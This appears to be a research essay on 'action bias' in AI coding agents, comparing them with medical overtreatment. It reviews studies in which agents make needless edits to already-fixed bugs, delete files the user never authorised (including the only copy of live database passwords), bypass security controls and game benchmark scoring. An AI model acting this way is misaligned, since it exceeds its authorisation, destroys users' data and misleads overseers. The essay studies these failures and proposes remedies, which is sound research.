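Some agents edited the code because they never noticed that the bug was already fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues had another model classify what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. When Sonnet 4.6 was given only the bug report, 35 of every 100 runs ended in a needless edit. The agent had acknowledged that the bug was already fixed in about 9 of those 35 runs but not in the other 26, so failure to notice explains most of the needless edits under that instruction.

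The comparison between instructions is better evidence of a bias. Sonnet 4.6 made needless edits in 34.5% of runs when told to reproduce and fix the bug, but in only 19.5% when also told that it could report the bug gone. Failure to notice that the bug was gone can't explain this difference, because the model acknowledged it at nearly the same rate in both cases (79.5% and 81.0%). The percentages are approximate because the classifying model missed about a quarter of the behaviours that human readers identified.

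In 87% of the runs with needless edits, the agent had fixed a problem similar to the one in the report. Some of these changes may have been improvements, and the test doesn't measure whether they did any damage. The researchers worry that programs will become steadily harder to maintain if agents handling thousands of changes a week keep making needless edits.

### The price of permission to do nothing

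Gloaguen and colleagues also tested for the opposite error, leaving code alone when it needs changing. They used 150 half-fixed bugs, which a weaker model had tried and failed to repair. The table shows how Sonnet 4.6 did with the bug report alone and with the instruction that allowed it to abstain.

| Per 100 bugs | Bug report only | Allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Already fixed: needless edits | 35.0 | 19.5 |
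| Half-fixed: wrongly left alone | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Half-fixed: successfully repaired | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| New: successfully repaired | 72.0 | 72.5 |

Permission to abstain cut needless edits from 35 to about 20 per 100 fixed bugs, but raised wrong abstentions from 71 to 81 per 100 half-fixed ones. If both errors are equally bad, the instruction is worthwhile when:

15.5 × (number of fixed bugs) > 10.6 × (number of half-fixed bugs)

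A team would need at least two reports of fixed bugs for every three reports of half-fixed ones. That ratio rises to about two to one if a wrong abstention is three times as bad as a needless edit. New bugs don't affect the calculation because the instruction made no clear difference to how often the agent repaired them.

Most of the extra abstentions did little direct harm. Sonnet 4.6 left about 11 more half-fixed bugs alone but repaired only about 3 fewer, because most of its edits to such bugs failed anyway. The larger danger is that the agent reports the bug as gone and people stop looking for it.

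The half-fixed bugs also cast doubt on "action bias", the researchers' name for the problem. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left 71% of half-fixed programs untouched, but only 65% of fully fixed ones. GPT-5.4 mini left 77% and 60.5% untouched. The comparison is rough because the half-fixed bugs were harder than average, but an agent that simply preferred to act would not leave broken code alone more often than working code. Like the emergency doctors who tested the wrong patients, the agents seem to have been poor at judging which cases needed action, and may also have preferred to act.

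### Doing more than was asked

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests and recorded whether they did anything the user hadn't authorised. In one test, the user asks for help tidying a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth holds the only copy of the passwords for a live database. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

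Some prompts stated what the user had authorised. The researchers removed that statement from 76 tasks and changed nothing else. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did something unauthorised. The runs in the table used Claude Code, which can also run other companies' models.

| Model | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
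| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The effect is probably smaller in general, because the researchers chose these tasks by hand. In a larger set of 500 tasks that also varied the wording, the files and other features, removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. The results also depended on the random seed used to generate the tasks. With a different seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

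The software around the model affected overstepping more than the model did. Across the 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop for user input before continuing. The researchers had switched off permission checks, so the 27.7% doesn't apply when a user approves each step. Based on a human check of 50 runs, about a quarter of the runs that the automatic rules flagged were false alarms.

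*SNARE*, a follow-up by Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), also found that the surrounding software matters most, but its results contradict the idea that OpenHands is the safe choice. It tested 20 combinations of software and model, and attributed 56% of the variation in overstepping to the software and 21% to the model. OpenHands running GLM-5 had the highest rate, 57.2%. SNARE used different tasks and also counted unrequested new files, which may explain the reversal. Overall, agents overstepped in 19.5% of its 10,000 runs, but this figure doesn't estimate how often they overstep in ordinary use, because SNARE deliberately searched for tasks that triggered overstepping.

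### Students and moral dilemmas

Outside software, the evidence is mixed. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, applies the term "intervention bias" to models that advise on which students need help. Eight weeks into a course, GPT-4o recommended action for 73.5% of 800 Open University students, whereas a rule Atkinson wrote flagged only 29.9%.

This is weak evidence. GPT-4o is an old model, the rule draws on students' final results, and nobody checked it against real advisers' judgement. Atkinson also works for the company whose system he compares with GPT-4o. His figures conflict too, because he reports 89.8% accuracy for GPT-4o in the same test, but a model that recommends unneeded action for 43.6% of students can be right about at most 56.4% of them.

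In a later test, Atkinson rewrote the prompt for another GPT-4o system to stress that most students need no help. Its error went from 28 percentage points too many recommendations to about 6 too few. The much smaller error suggests that GPT-4o's readiness to recommend action depends heavily on its instructions, although Atkinson presents the result as proof that prompts can't fix the bias.

Models can also lean toward inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of several chat models and a representative sample of Americans to the same moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, more often endorsing inaction when acting would have broken a moral rule but done more good. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so the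 same model could advise against an action under one wording and against refraining from it under another.

The contrast could arise because a model given a moral dilemma has to make a judgement about causing harm, while a model given a bug report has reason to think somebody wants a repair. A single bias toward action or inaction in every setting would not produce both results.

### Do agents also ask too often?

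Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about AI agents and found 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in ways the user didn't want. The agent went beyond the task in 7.5% of these reports and took a serious step without asking in 4.2%. Only 1.2% were about an agent that held back too much by asking for permission needlessly.

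That is nearly ten complaints about overstepping or not asking for each complaint about asking too much. The researchers warn against using the Reddit counts to estimate how common each failure is. People post about what upsets them, and the 73 experienced users the researchers surveyed rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control.

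The ratings still matter for deciding how cautious an agent should be. If users mind a needless question much less than an unauthorised deletion, an agent should ask even when it probably has permission, for the same reason that a doctor should treat an unlikely disease if the treatment is nearly harmless.

### Is training the cause?

Helpfulness training uses human ratings or automatic rewards to train a language model to do what users ask and complete tasks. It could make an agent act too readily in several ways, but researchers have measured only some of the steps involved.

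Human ratings are the training-related cause that has been suspected the longest. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one, and so did models trained to predict people's ratings. This evidence comes from chat models that are now several generations old. The models also showed some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so the ratings can't be its only source.

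In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) extend this to agents, arguing that rewarding a model for agreeing with users also teaches it to go ahead with a task when it should stop. This is plausible because an agent that "repairs" working code has accepted the user's mistaken claim that there is a bug. However, they don't measure whether training that makes a chatbot more agreeable makes an agent edit more.

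Gloaguen and colleagues say the needless edits "likely" come from the tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model tries to solve problems and a program rewards its successes. If every training problem contains a real bug, leaving the code alone never earns a reward. They didn't train any models to test this explanation. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on real bugs only and the other on a mixture that includes bugs already fixed, and then compare them on both fixed and half-fixed bugs.

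The scoring could have the same effect even if some problems have no solution. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and loses λ points for a wrong answer. If p is its probability of being right, answering beats abstaining when:

p − (1 − p)λ > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

This is the same rule as the treatment threshold, with a benefit of 1 for a right answer and a harm of λ for a wrong one. If λ is 0, wrong answers carry no penalty and the model should always guess. If λ is 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and if λ is 9, only when it is more than 90% likely.

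Many tests of agents score a wrong action no worse than abstention. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite research showing that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card. But scoring can also reward inaction by accident. They mention τ-bench, a test on which an agent that returned nothing scored 38%, more than GPT-4o.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. Models trained with small penalties answered nearly everything, while those trained with large penalties often abstained. This is good evidence that rewards can set a model's willingness to answer. It doesn't show that rewards caused the needless edits in FixedBench, and solving a logic puzzle is much simpler than maintaining a program.

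### Comparing models before and after training

Comparisons of related models come closer to testing whether existing training methods have this effect. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions had missing details, false premises or no known answer. Models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were made from. Training reduced abstention even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of that training.

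The reasoning models in those comparisons had mostly learned by imitating worked solutions, so the result isn't a direct test of reinforcement learning. The comparisons also measured the effect of training, whereas the FixedBench experiment varied how long one trained model reasoned. Reasoning training can make a model less willing to abstain even if reasoning for longer doesn't reduce that willingness further.

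Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with and without the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They concluded that this training probably caused both the omission bias and the tendency to answer "no". Their result fits poorly with the idea that helpfulness training simply produces a bias toward action, since the training seems to have made these models favour inaction.

Both sets of results may arise because training teaches a model what a good response usually looks like in each setting: a patch after a bug report, an answer after a maths question, and caution after a question about causing harm. This explanation resembles the norm-theory account of doctors and goalkeepers, and is just as easy to fit to any behaviour after the fact. Training can evidently make models abstain more or less often, but the idea that it contributes to needless edits by coding agents remains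 a conjecture.

### How far agents resemble clinicians

AI agents and doctors are most alike in how expectations shape what counts as success. A patient's visit and a bug report both imply that something is wrong and that somebody should fix it. Sonnet 4.6 made fewer needless edits when its instructions described "no change" as an acceptable result. Similarly, a doctor may find it easier to wait when waiting is a named plan.

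Like doctors, agents act on chance findings. An agent looking for a bug that no longer exists often finds a similar problem and changes that instead, and each change can create new faults for someone to investigate. The setting also affects both agents and doctors. Sonnet 4.6 behaved very differently in Claude Code and OpenHands, and Medicare patients got different amounts of care after they moved.

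The causes of overtreatment apply less well to AI agents. A coding agent doesn't earn fees or risk being sued, and these tests don't show that it anticipates regret. Its habits are also easier to change. One added instruction cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate of needless edits by 28 percentage points, while publicity about low-value care seldom changed what doctors did.

Researchers can also find out what would have happened if an agent had done nothing, which doctors rarely can. They can restore the original program, run the same agent again and compare the results. In everyday use, though, a developer who accepts a needless edit may be misled much as a doctor is, because the program works afterwards and the agent appears to have fixed it.

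### Making agents hold back when they should

The easiest remedy is to give the agent better evidence. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 made fewer needless edits when it had the change history and a working setup, and fewer still when it also had a test for the bug. A good test can also show whether a bug is fully or only half fixed, which permission to abstain can't do, though Gloaguen and colleagues didn't try this on the half-fixed set.

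Users can also state what they authorise. Some respondents to the survey by Mittal and colleagues had started doing this after a failure, and one now also reads every change before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary. Reading the changes catches needless edits but happens too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

For actions that nobody can undo, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose checks outside the model that can block its next step if information is missing, an assumption is unconfirmed, or it lacks authority. For example, if a user asks a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus", the agent has to ask which Sarah, how much and why. If it can't tell whether an earlier payment went through, it gets one attempt to find out, and then hands the task to a person.

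In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios with seven model families, such checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. They also interfered with some legitimate work, with usability on authorised tasks between 75% and 92%. A company could use stricter checks for payments and deletions and looser ones for easily reversed changes.

Training could reward abstention directly by including tasks where the right result is no change. Such training needs both programs that have been repaired and programs that only look repaired, like the half-fixed bugs. Otherwise, a model could earn the reward by learning to leave any recently edited code alone.
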